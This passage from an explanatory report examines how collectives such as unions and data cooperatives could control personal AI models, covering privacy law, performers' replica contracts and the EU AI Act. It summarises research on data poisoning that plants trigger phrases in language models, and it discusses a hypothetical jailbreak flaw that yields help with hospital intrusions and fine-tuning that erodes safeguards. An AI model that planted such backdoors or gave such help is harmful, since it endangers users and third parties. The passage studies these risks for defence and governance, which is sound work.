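| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz after promising not to identify them | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Face recognition models trained on users' photos, as well as the retained photos |
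| WW International | 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data and algorithms built on it |
| Ring | 2023 | It let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and algorithms developed from them |

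In most of these cases, the company had obtained or kept the data wrongly. The FTC's order against Rite Aid also responded to what the company's system did to people. It is therefore the closest precedent for someone complaining about a model's behaviour, though the FTC would not take up a complaint about only a few rude letters.

Individuals cannot demand that the FTC order a company to delete a model. Congress gave the agency the job of enforcing the FTC Act, and courts do not let private citizens sue under the Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A user can complain, but the FTC chooses its cases. Most of its deletion orders were also settlements, which bind only the company that agreed to them. Deletion is also little use to someone who wants to keep their assistant and have it behave better.

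Since January 2025, California's privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Residents can ask a business covered by the law to delete personal information it collected from them, and can authorise an agent to make the request. A cooperative could be that agent for all its Californian members. If the business refused, enforcement would generally be up to state authorities, because the law lets individuals sue mainly over data breaches.

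### Which rights a collective can exercise

GEMA could sue over nine songs because songwriters can hand management of their copyrights to a society. GEMA has more than 100,000 members, according to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025), few of whom could have afforded to sue OpenAI alone. A trust or cooperative that held its members' copyrights could sue on their behalf in much the same way.

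Data protection rights are harder to pool. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person appoint a nonprofit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf and, where national law permits, to claim compensation. The body must have public-interest aims and work in data protection. A cooperative that paid dividends would not qualify, and one that only ran its members' assistants might not either. EU countries may also let qualifying bodies act without anyone's instructions. Article 80 does not cover ordinary requests for access or erasure, but a member can authorise an agent to make them, much as the choirs' soloists did.

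The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 defines data cooperatives as organizations that help members exercise their rights, discuss how others should use their data, and negotiate terms before members consent. A registered cooperative must act in its members' best interests when it helps them with their rights, a duty close to a trustee's. But the Act's preamble states that rights under the GDPR are personal and that nobody can waive them. The cooperative can therefore advise a member and negotiate for her, but it cannot take over her rights.

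This protects members from their own collective. The singer who put her voice model into an irrevocable trust could still withdraw consent to the use of her voice data, whatever the founding document said. It also weakens the collective's bargaining position, because the collective cannot promise a developer that its members' data will stay available.

The Act regulates services that connect people with outside users of their data, so a cooperative that only trained assistants for its own members would probably fall outside it. A cooperative that also licensed members' data to developers would have to run the licensing through a separate legal entity. The cooperative could use the data handled there only to pass it on to those developers, not to train its own models.

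In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the 2022 Data Governance Act and moving a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Intermediaries could choose whether to register, and could separate their services internally instead of setting up a separate entity. The same package would give people an unconditional right to object when developers rely on legitimate interests to train AI on their data. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the changes, and the 2022 Act applies until new rules take effect.

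The Data Act may already help a cooperative move its model weights off a cloud service. Since September 2025 it has given cloud customers a right to switch providers and take their data and digital assets with them, and from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch. The provider can hold back its own trade secrets and intellectual property. A cooperative that used rented machines to train adapters for an open-weight model would therefore have a good argument that the adapters were its own to take, but the argument would be much weaker for adapters built on the provider's secret model.

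### Owning an AI twin, or moving the data behind it

Some lawyers think people should own models of themselves outright. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, define an AI twin as a digital entity that imitates a particular person's knowledge, personality, voice or behaviour. They acknowledge that most legal scholars reject ownership of data, but argue that this is partly because the word "data" was too vague. They say property law requires a clearly defined asset, exclusive control over it, and value to the owner. They think personal data meets all three requirements when someone keeps it in a store that only she can open, and that owning the data leads to owning the twin.

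They call the data the "ghost" and the software and machines the "shell". They say ownership of the twin should depend on the ghost, because the ghost makes the twin unique and the shell can be replaced. They add that ownership would be an illusion if the provider could cut the person off from her twin or she could not move it between platforms.

The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that Apple, Google and Meta helped to found, proposes in *AI & Data Portability* that users should be able to move their personal data, including data that customises a service, but not training data or model weights. In an earlier post, *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024), it says this is because training that is not specific to a user is commercially sensitive and probably affects her experience far more than any customisation does.

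The dispute is partly about whether a personal model's value comes from the person or from the underlying model. In Sui and colleagues' film-tagging test, the unadapted model was already about three-quarters as accurate as one with a private adapter, so most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, or "shell". A voice clone might give a different result, since a clone of a singer is only valuable if it sounds like that singer.

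Jurcys and colleagues' argument also requires exclusive control, which most people do not have. The woman lacks it because her adapter sits on a company's machines. They can fairly say that the law should give her that control, but then control would be a result of ownership, not a reason for it. Their case for a single owner who bears all the consequences of her decisions also ignores the friend, who is harmed when the adapter repeats a secret.

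The Data Transfer Initiative's reason for excluding weights does not really apply to an adapter either, since an adapter is specific to one user. But if the base model is closed, the adapter is useless elsewhere, so the user gains more from receiving her messages, profile and the examples used to train the adapter. If the base model is open, she can run the adapter herself, so the company has little excuse to withhold it.

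Even the narrower demand is only partly met. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) reports that users can move "memory" in and out of Claude and can usually download their chat histories, but calls progress inconsistent and very incomplete. Much of what makes an assistant personal is now in the files, memory and permissions of the software around the model. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (Riley, 2025), by the initiative's director, excludes data combined with other users' data from what a person should be able to take. Under that rule, a member who left a cooperative that pooled its members' data could not claim any part of its shared bank of adapter parts.

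### Demands and their legal basis

The table assumes that the member lives in the EU, except where it mentions the United States.

| Demand | Legal basis | What a trust or cooperative adds |
|---|---|---|
| See the data behind the model | GDPR right of access | It can send requests as an agent and compare the answers that different members receive |
| Move messages and chat histories | GDPR right to portability | It can offer somewhere to move them to |
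| Keep data out of the next training run | Objection, or withdrawal of consent | It can organise many members to act at once |
| Remove data from trained weights | GDPR right to erasure, if the weights contain personal data | It can retrain an adapter that it holds, or bring a complaint if it qualifies under Article 80 |
| Stop a model from reproducing letters or songs | Copyright, with courts divided over the weights themselves | A great deal, since it can hold members' copyrights and sue |
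| Get a copy of the adapter | A contract, or possibly the Data Act's switching rules | It can negotiate the contract or rent the machines itself |
| Change how the model behaves | A contract | It can order retraining if it has the weights |
| Keep the model running | A contract | It can run its own copy of an open-weight model |
| Have an unlawfully built model destroyed | An order from a data protection regulator, or from the FTC in the United States | It can gather evidence and complain, but the regulator decides |

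## Bargaining without owning the model: performers' unions and pooled data

A contract can give people things that data protection and copyright law do not, such as a say in how others use a model of them, but few people could negotiate one alone. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, and Equity, its British counterpart, have bargained for thousands of performers over digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Neither union owns the replicas, so if performers can control them this way, people with other kinds of personal model may not need collective ownership either.

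### What actors won in 2023

Before the 2023 actors' strike, the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the replicas for any purpose, including training AI, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. The studios disputed this account at the time. The strike lasted 118 days, and SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) summarised the resulting terms for the members voting on them.

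A studio that wants to scan an actor it has hired for a film must give her 48 hours' notice and get her consent in a clause or document that she signs separately. If she isn't otherwise working that day, the studio usually owes her a day's pay. It then needs her consent to use the replica, with a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do, unless the scene stays substantially as she performed it or as it was scripted. The producer estimates how many days she would have needed to play the scenes herself and pays her for that many days, unless her salary already covered the work.

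To use the replica in another film, the studio generally has to ask her again when it is making that film and pay at least the union's minimum day rate. Her consent continues after her death unless she has limited it.

The studio owns the replica throughout. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) told members that the employer "legally owns all materials created when you work on a motion picture" and that the consent rules limit what it may do with them. If the studio went bankrupt and another company bought its assets, the buyer would also need the performer's consent. But the 2023 agreement had no rules on how studios must store replicas.

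A performer can refuse a scan, but SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that the producer can then refuse to hire her. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an actor who needs the work has less choice. She at least learns about the scan before she arrives on set. The union failed to win a right of consent over AI training. If a studio alters a performer's recorded performance without permission, an arbitrator can award her money but cannot make the studio restore the original.

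### Video games and the 2026 renewal

The same union's video game agreement, which members approved in 2025, sets pay for voice replicas by the line. A line is about ten words, so 3,000 words of generated dialogue count as 300 lines. FKKS's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports that the employer must disclose beforehand whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether the role involves profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, the employer cannot get consent for future games when it first hires a performer. Within 90 days of a game's release, it must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. Without that report, a performer would have to play the whole game to find out what her voice had been used to say, and she might still miss some of it.

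The current film and television agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several fixes to the 2023 terms. Studios can now build a replica from a film's footage without scanning the performer, and the new agreement makes clear that such a replica gets the same protection as a scanned one. "Scripted" now refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day she performed the scene, so a studio cannot rewrite the scene afterwards and treat the change as something she agreed to. In productions that start filming from July 2027, studios will also need a performer's consent to use a replica to dub her into another language.

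Under other new terms, the studio must restrict access to the replica to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to prevent copying. If it sells the replica, it remains responsible for what the buyer does, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. Serpentine's licence for the choral recordings has no comparable protection for models.

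The union made less progress on "synthetics", AI-generated performers that resemble no real person. Before the talks, people expected the union to propose that studios using synthetics pay into a fund what a human would have earned. The studios would not accept this, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. They agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The agreement does not define that phrase. The union can take a dispute to arbitration, where damages can exceed what the human would have earned. That risk might deter a cautious studio, but one that expects to save millions might accept it.

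### Terms that bind the model and terms that bind its use

A union can bargain over whether a company makes a model and what happens to the file, or over how the company uses the model. The table sorts the main American terms into these two groups. The commercials agreement is a separate contract from 2025.

| Term | Agreement | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent before a scan | Film and television, since 2023 | The making of the model |
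| Consent before training AI on performers' data | Commercials | The making of the model |
| Limits on access and copying | Film and television, since 2026 | The model |
| Duties that continue after a sale | Film and television, since 2026 | The model |
| Consent and pay for a new project | Film and television, and video games | Its use |
| Pay by the line and a report on usage | Video games | Its use |
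| Consent to dubbing by replica | Film and television, from July 2027 | Its use |
| No use in a strike where consent is required | Film and television, since 2026 | Its use |

None of these terms entitles a performer to a copy of her replica, or lets her retrain it or have it destroyed. Like the woman with the faulty assistant, she would have to trust whoever holds the weights. But she can stop the replica from appearing in the next film, and she gets paid if she agrees. Most people have no such veto or pay when an assistant is trained on their messages.

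The contracts differ most on training. In commercials, companies cannot train AI on performers' data without consent, according to SAG-AFTRA. In film and television, a studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial, public AI system on performances only has to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence. The union can bring up payment but cannot refuse the licence. The wording also seems to exempt a studio from these requirements when it trains its own model on its own archive.

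### What the strikes cost

The City's *Actors Union Strike Settlement Tackles Streaming and AI Concerns* (2023) reported that film and television production had been close to a standstill since May 2023. The writers struck first, for 148 days, and the actors joined them in July, losing almost four months of screen work. Warner Bros. Discovery, just one of the studios involved, told investors in September that the strikes would reduce its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million.

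In a booklet urging members to vote yes, the union projected that the 2023 agreement would bring more than $1 billion in new pay and benefits. That figure covers wages and streaming payments as well as AI. We can't say what a strike over replicas alone would have cost or won.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that the video game strike lasted nearly a year and temporarily halted much of the work on games. SAG-AFTRA members approved the deal that ended it with 95.04% of the vote, and the deal raised pay by 15.17% immediately, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. It also lets performers suspend their consent to replicas during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing dialogue in the strikers' own voices, and a strike would put less pressure on the company as replicas improved.

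Long strikes have not always produced the strongest terms. The union struck for 118 days without winning a requirement for consent to AI training from the studios, but later secured one in the commercials agreement without a strike. Under that agreement, an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside a human actor owes one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025). Advertisers may have conceded more easily because an old commercial is worth little as training data, whereas a studio's film library might be worth a great deal.

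There was no film strike in 2026 either. Talks began in February, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement*. The studios wanted four years of stability instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only once the studios had made it worthwhile. Both sides had been through the 2023 strike and knew how damaging a breakdown would be. Members approved the agreement by 91.4%, but only 19.3% of them voted, according to Screen Daily. That turnout is lower than the attendance at any of READ-COOP's general meetings. Bargaining power does not seem to require high turnout, but it does require the studios to believe that members would stop work.

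### Equity's threat to refuse scans

Equity made a narrower threat in December 2025, when it asked performers who had worked under its film and television agreements whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set. Screen Daily reported that 75% of the 7,746 eligible members voted, and 99% of them said yes. According to InPublishing, the ballot was not binding, and members who refused scans would have had no legal protection for industrial action without a further, statutory ballot.

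A performer who refuses a scan gives up much less than one who refuses to work, since she can keep acting and earning. Her refusal also hurts the producer less, particularly now that studios can make replicas from ordinary footage. Refusing scans is therefore useful for getting negotiations moving, but it would quickly lose force if producers stopped needing scans. A contract that covers replicas however the producer makes them would protect performers better.

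Equity also benefited from the American settlement. After SAG-AFTRA's members approved their 2026 terms, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard", according to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*. Many of the same companies make films in both countries, so they could hardly argue that the terms were unworkable.

In November 2026 Equity recommended a three-year offer from Pact, the British producers' association. The offer combined AI protections with pay rises of 24% on the biggest films and 9% in television (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Almost 8,000 members could vote on it until 30 November. Under the offer, a producer would get permission to use a digital replica in a specific project instead of "blanket consent" (Cedar News, 2026, *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'*).

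On the day the ballot closed, Equity published an open letter asking the British government for "personality rights" over a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes its complaint that replicas "can be generated by anyone and made to do anything". More than 6,000 people signed, according to Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*. The letter shows why a union with a good contract still wants legislation. Pact's members will ask before using an actor's replica, but the contract doesn't bind strangers, and owning the official replica would not help the actor against them either.

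### Withholding, spoiling and redirecting data

The woman with the faulty assistant is a customer of the company, not an employee, so she has no work to withhold, but she does have data. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Data Leverage* that because many technologies depend on the public's data, people can put pressure on companies by changing what they contribute. They describe three ways to do this. In a data strike, people stop contributing data or delete what they have contributed, which affects only models trained afterwards. In data poisoning, they contribute data meant to make the technology work worse. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to an organisation they prefer, such as a competitor.

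A simple calculation shows why users may have more leverage if they give their data to a rival than if they only withdraw it. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of training data. (OpenAI researchers measured an exponent close to this for language models in 2020.) If a tenth of users withdraw their data before training, the error rises by only about 1%, and the company might not notice. If the same people give their data to a rival that has no other data, the rival's error will be about 26% higher than the company's was. That may be good enough to attract customers, provided the rival can pay for the training. A cooperative with its own model could be that rival, which is one way ownership adds to leverage.

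Unions have further advantages over people who pool data. In the United States, a recognised union bargains for everyone in the group it represents, including those who voted against it, so nobody can undercut the others by accepting worse terms. A data strike binds only those who join it, and others can benefit from its success without taking part, a free-rider problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. American competition law also exempts unions from many rules against price-fixing, but a group of independent people who agreed on a price for their data might not qualify.

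### How small a collective can steer a classifier

People can also influence a model by coordinating what they contribute. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to do this. They consider a company that uses data from many people to train a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. Some of these people agree to add the same signal to their data and attach the same label to it, so that the classifier will later give that label to any data containing the signal. Freelancers, for example, might want a job site to associate a certain phrase in a CV with a certain skill.

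Their measure of success is

S(α) = Pr{f(g(x)) = y*}, for x drawn from P₀

Here α is the collective's share of the training data, P₀ is the distribution of the data before anyone changed it, x is an example from it, g adds the signal, f is the trained classifier, and y* is the label the collective wants. S(α) is therefore the chance that an ordinary example gets the desired label once somebody has added the signal. The paper proves that

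S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

The remaining symbols are:

- ξ is an upper limit on how common the signal was already, as a share of the original data.
- Δ measures how strongly the original data pointed to some other label. For each example carrying the signal, take the probability of its most likely label and subtract the probability of y*. Δ is the largest such difference, so it is never more than 1.
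- ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. The classifier must be the best possible for some distribution within a distance ε of the real training data, where distance means the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.

The table takes the least favourable value of Δ, which is 1, and a perfect classifier, with ε at 0.

| How common the signal already was (ξ) | Guaranteed success with 1% of the data | Guaranteed success with 0.1% of the data |
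|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | None |

A collective can be very small if its signal is rare enough. To guarantee 90% success under these assumptions, its share of the data needs to be about ten times the share that already carried the signal. If ε were 0.05, every guarantee would fall by about 5.3 percentage points. The guarantees are minimums, so a collective might do better.

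Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform. They trained a BERT-type language model, small by current standards, to identify people's skills, and in some runs they planted a signal in a fraction of the CVs. Over more than 2,000 training runs, the results closely matched the theory, and collectives that made up a very small fraction of the data gained a good deal of control over the model's answers.

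### Larger models and rival collectives

The bound does not transfer easily to a modern assistant because it assumes that the company trains a near-optimal classifier on one body of data, in which the collective's share is α. A large model learns from trillions of words of general text, then from examples the company has chosen, and often from a scoring model as well. Ten thousand people with 5 million tokens of messages each would supply about 0.33% of a 15-trillion-token training set, if the company used all of it. The later stages could include none of their data and can override what the model learned earlier, so this seemingly sufficient share may not be enough. Developers also filter out duplicates and odd-looking text, which may remove the signal. An assistant also writes whole letters, so the collective has no single label to target.

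The share may also be the wrong thing to measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. But making a model produce gibberish is much easier than making it more honest, so this is evidence that a group could disrupt a model, not that it could govern one. Unlike a union, which can announce a strike and call it off when the employer gives way, a group that has secretly damaged a model cannot reliably undo the damage, and it also hurts users who had no part in the dispute.

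*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives the first theory of several groups acting on the same model at once, and finds that the result depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also studies this case. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds for groups whose members do not all act as planned. For example, if a fifth of the members of a collective with a 1% share forgot to add the signal, its effective share would fall to 0.8%.

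*Crowding Out The Noise* examines companies that train with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no one person's data can affect the model much. The same noise makes it harder for a small collective to affect the model. A cooperative that demanded this protection for its members would give up some of their bargaining power, though most members would probably accept that.

### MIDATA, Driver's Seat and LunaDNA

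Organisations that have pooled people's data have mostly sold or supplied it for research. Their record is better evidence about income from data than about power over models.

MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and decide, study by study, which researchers may use it. An ethics committee reviews the studies. Thousands of people used one of its apps to record their hay fever symptoms for research. MIDATA does not pay people for data because it believes money would distort their decisions. Its income comes from the projects that use the platform. Members can refuse to share their data and can vote on how the cooperative runs, but a researcher who takes the data under those terms still builds and keeps any resulting model, as with the choirs.

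Driver's Seat, an American cooperative launched in 2019, collected data from drivers who worked for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Its app showed drivers what they earned per hour after expenses, so they could choose better times and places to work. This gave them information that the companies had kept from them, but did not let them change the algorithms that set their pay. The cooperative also planned to sell combined data to city transport agencies and share the profits with drivers. Driver's Seat no longer seems to be operating. Few agencies buy such data, and those that do buy it irregularly. An app that depends on other companies' apps also needs constant repair.

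LunaDNA came closest to paying people with ownership. From late 2018 it gave company shares to people who contributed genetic and health data. At 7 cents a share, the results of a consumer DNA test earned 50 shares, worth $3.50, and a whole genome earned 300, worth $21. Even at full valuation, ten thousand genomes, which are about as personal as data can be, would have been worth only $210,000. If researchers paid for access, shareholders could receive part of the profits. But a separate company, LunaPBC, managed the business, so the shares were mainly a claim on money. LunaPBC closed the platform in early 2024.

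Like The Good Data, all these projects needed many contributors to attract buyers, but people had little reason to contribute until there were buyers. MIDATA has lasted longer than the others, perhaps because it never promised its members an income.

### What one person's data is worth

Critics can reasonably say that these prices were low because one person's data is worth very little to a developer. Under the earlier formula, if one of 10,000 contributors withdraws, the model's error rises by about a thousandth of one percent, so the company has little reason to negotiate with her. Pooling the data adds less bargaining power than it might seem to, because a developer can often find ten thousand other people who write ordinary emails.

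Contributors have more bargaining power when data is scarce. If only 20 people had contributed, one person's withdrawal would raise the error by about 0.5%, roughly 500 times as much. A company developing a test for a rare disease may need data from most of the patients who have it, so a patients' group could insist on conditions, including a copy of the model. Te Hiku's recordings were also valuable because they were scarce, but scarcity can end without warning, as it did when OpenAI trained on Māori audio from the internet.

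The data for a personal model is the scarcest kind, because only one person can supply it. That is why an actor can earn at least the union's minimum day rate, now more than $1,200, for a day's work by her replica, while LunaDNA valued a whole genome at $21. The studio wants her in particular. If any convincing face would satisfy the studio, it can use a synthetic performer and loses nothing if she refuses. By trying to make synthetic performers expensive, SAG-AFTRA is therefore also trying to protect the price of replicas.

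The woman's writing style is as distinctive as an actor's face, but only she wants an assistant that writes like her. If she leaves, the company loses little more than her subscription. Losing ten thousand subscribers at once would be more serious, and they could threaten to leave together without owning a model, provided they had another service to switch to.

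## Safety oversight when a collective holds the model

If ten thousand people left a company together and set up a cooperative, the cooperative would take over the company's job of keeping their assistants safe. Suppose it hosts an adapter for each member on an open-weight base model with 70 billion weights. A year later, someone discovers that the base model gives detailed help with breaking into hospital computers when a request is phrased a certain way. The laboratory that made the model had added safeguards (training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing serious harm), but these don't catch that phrasing. The assistants still write members' letters well, so few members have reason to notice the problem.

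### Who learns of the flaw

The person who discovers a flaw in the model might work for the laboratory, or be an outside researcher or a criminal, and may not know that the cooperative exists. Anyone can download an open-weight model without telling its maker what they plan to build. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Such a count would not include adapters that a cooperative kept private. Since nobody is likely to contact the cooperative about a flaw, it needs a named person to follow the laboratory's notices and new security research.

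The collective could do its own search for flaws in the model, but they are hard to find. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that engineers can map ordinary code to what it does and search it for mistakes, whereas finding a flaw in weights or training data takes more expertise and special detectors.

### Who can patch the model or withdraw it

The laboratory can retrain its model and publish corrected weights, but it cannot recall the old ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the host of a closed model can give every user a fix, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install it. The cooperative's own operator therefore has to install the corrected weights.

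The operator can switch off all ten thousand assistants within minutes or, less drastically, put a filter in front of the model to block the known phrasing and similar ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that people who hold an open model can easily disable such tools. Members who use the model through the cooperative's servers do not hold it, so the filter stays on. But a filter written in a hurry will miss some phrasings, so the cooperative still needs corrected weights.

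### Moving ten thousand adapters to corrected weights

The old adapters may not suit the corrected weights. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) copied personal adapters for film tagging onto a refreshed version of the same base model. The adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the refreshed models missed 23% of the answers the old ones had got right. The cooperative should therefore expect to retrain them.

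On the earlier estimate, each adapter takes 4.4 chip-hours, close to the four hours that *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example. Ten thousand adapters would take 44,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on a hundred rented chips, and cost $132,000. The method in *ReLoRA* starts from the old adapter and the change in the base model instead of from nothing, and it restored adapters up to 8.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with. At that speed the cooperative could finish in about two days, though it should not plan on the best case.

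Retraining also requires the members' training examples, which *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) notes may no longer be available because of privacy policies, licences or expired storage. Chen and colleagues get around this by running the old personal model one last time, recording its answers, and training the new adapter to match them. On film tags, the results came within 1.7 points of proper retraining. If the old assistants had a safety flaw, though, the cooperative would be training new ones to imitate them, and would have to check that the new ones had not learned the flaw too.

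### Tuning that weakens safeguards by accident

Even if the corrected base model is safe, the adapters may not be. *SafeTune* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary tuning without harmful examples makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have found this effect in several families of open-weight models, with both adapters and full retraining. In one comparison in *SafeGene* (2026), attempts to draw out harmful answers succeeded 32.21% of the time before tuning and 39.91% afterwards.

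Researchers disagree about how often this happens to well-meaning users. An earlier study concluded that they were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident when tuning it for a specific task. *DataRx* (2026) disputes that conclusion after testing task tuning on several models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical tuning made one family of models safer and three others less safe. A cooperative can't predict from these results how tuning on ten years of somebody's messages will affect the safety of her assistant, so it has to test the tuned model.

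Testing every adapter is affordable. Running 300 test requests on each of 10,000 adapters would produce 3 million answers. At 500 tokens an answer, that would take about 1,460 chip-hours, or $4,400, assuming that chips work a tenth as efficiently as in training. Reviewing the failures would be harder. If every adapter gave a harmful answer once in a thousand requests, about 26% of them would fail at least one test, leaving 2,600 assistants for people to investigate. The tests would also need to cover languages other than English, since *Lost in Refusal* (2026) points to evidence that harmless tuning affects safety unevenly across languages.

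The cooperative might do better to add a shared safety adapter. *SafeGene* describes a reusable one that cut the success rate of attacks to 28.44% while barely changing how well the models did their tasks. That rate is lower than before tuning, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

### Who may refuse

The laboratory may refuse to correct a model it no longer sells or supports. The cooperative would then have to repair the weights itself or move everybody to another base model.

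Members may refuse to shut down a model. A charter that requires notice before the cooperative retires a base model protects members from losing their assistants overnight, but in an emergency it would keep a dangerous model running. The charter needs an exception for such cases. For example, the operator could suspend a model immediately. The board would then have to confirm the suspension within three days, and members could review it afterwards.

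One member might prefer her old assistant to the retrained one. The cooperative can decline to host the old one, but if she has already copied her adapter and the old base model to her own computer, she can keep running them there. Members' ability to take their models with them makes ownership worth having, but it also lets them avoid the cooperative's safety rules. This adds little danger in the hospital case, because a criminal could have downloaded the base model without joining the cooperative.

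| Step | The cooperative | A company that hosts its own base model and all adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the flaw | Relies mostly on the laboratory and outside researchers | Can also find it in customers' requests |
| Correcting the base model | Waits for the laboratory or attempts a repair | Retrains the model |
| Withdrawing the old version | Removes it from its own machines | Removes it everywhere, unless someone has stolen the weights |
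| Retesting adapters | Can show members the results | Can keep the results to itself |
| Refusing or delaying | Board, members and anyone with a copy | The company |

The company would probably act faster. But it could decide on its own to leave a profitable model running, and its customers might never learn about the flaw.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the definition of a deployer, which excludes "personal non-professional activity". The cooperative and its members can therefore have quite different legal positions.

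| Who | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose model | It developed and released the base model |
| The cooperative | Provider of an AI system | It built the assistant and offers it under its own name |
| A member writing to her sister | None | Her use is purely personal |
| A member answering her clients | Deployer | Her use is professional |
| A member who sets her assistant to rank job applicants | Possibly provider of a high-risk system | She has given the assistant a high-risk purpose |

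Restricting the service to members would probably not change the cooperative's role. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, generally treats a firm as a provider even if it hosts a model only for its own staff. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that the Act may cover models never released to the public.

The cooperative has also modified a general-purpose model ten thousand times, so it may now count as the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

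An adapter comes nowhere near this. At six calculations per weight per token, training the base model on 15 trillion tokens took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

and going through a member's 5 million tokens three times takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 6.3 × 10¹⁸ calculations

or a millionth as many. All ten thousand adapters together would use 1%.

If the modifier neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold for a base model without systemic risk is instead about 3.3 × 10²² calculations. Training a single adapter would still take about 5,000 times less than that, but training a shared bank of adapter parts on all ten thousand histories would take about 6.3 × 10²² and exceed the threshold. The cooperative should therefore keep a record of the laboratory's published figures. If it did become a provider, it would normally have to document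 only its own changes and data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's page still had the 2025 text in late August 2026, and the one-third threshold appears unchanged.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to its safety, since very little tuning can weaken its safeguards. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed instead. That would catch an adapter that had lost its safeguards, but every small cooperative would have to run the measurements. The present rule doesn't require this work, but it can miss such an adapter.

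When the hospital flaw appears, quite possibly nobody has to report it to anyone. The Act presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This base model used fewer, so unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk, its laboratory has no duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If the laboratory released the model under a truly open licence and earns nothing from it, it does not have to give the cooperative technical documentation either. The cooperative has no duty under the Act to retest its adapters as long as the assistant is not high-risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same pattern in other regimes, which attach duties to the computation used in training and none to running a model.

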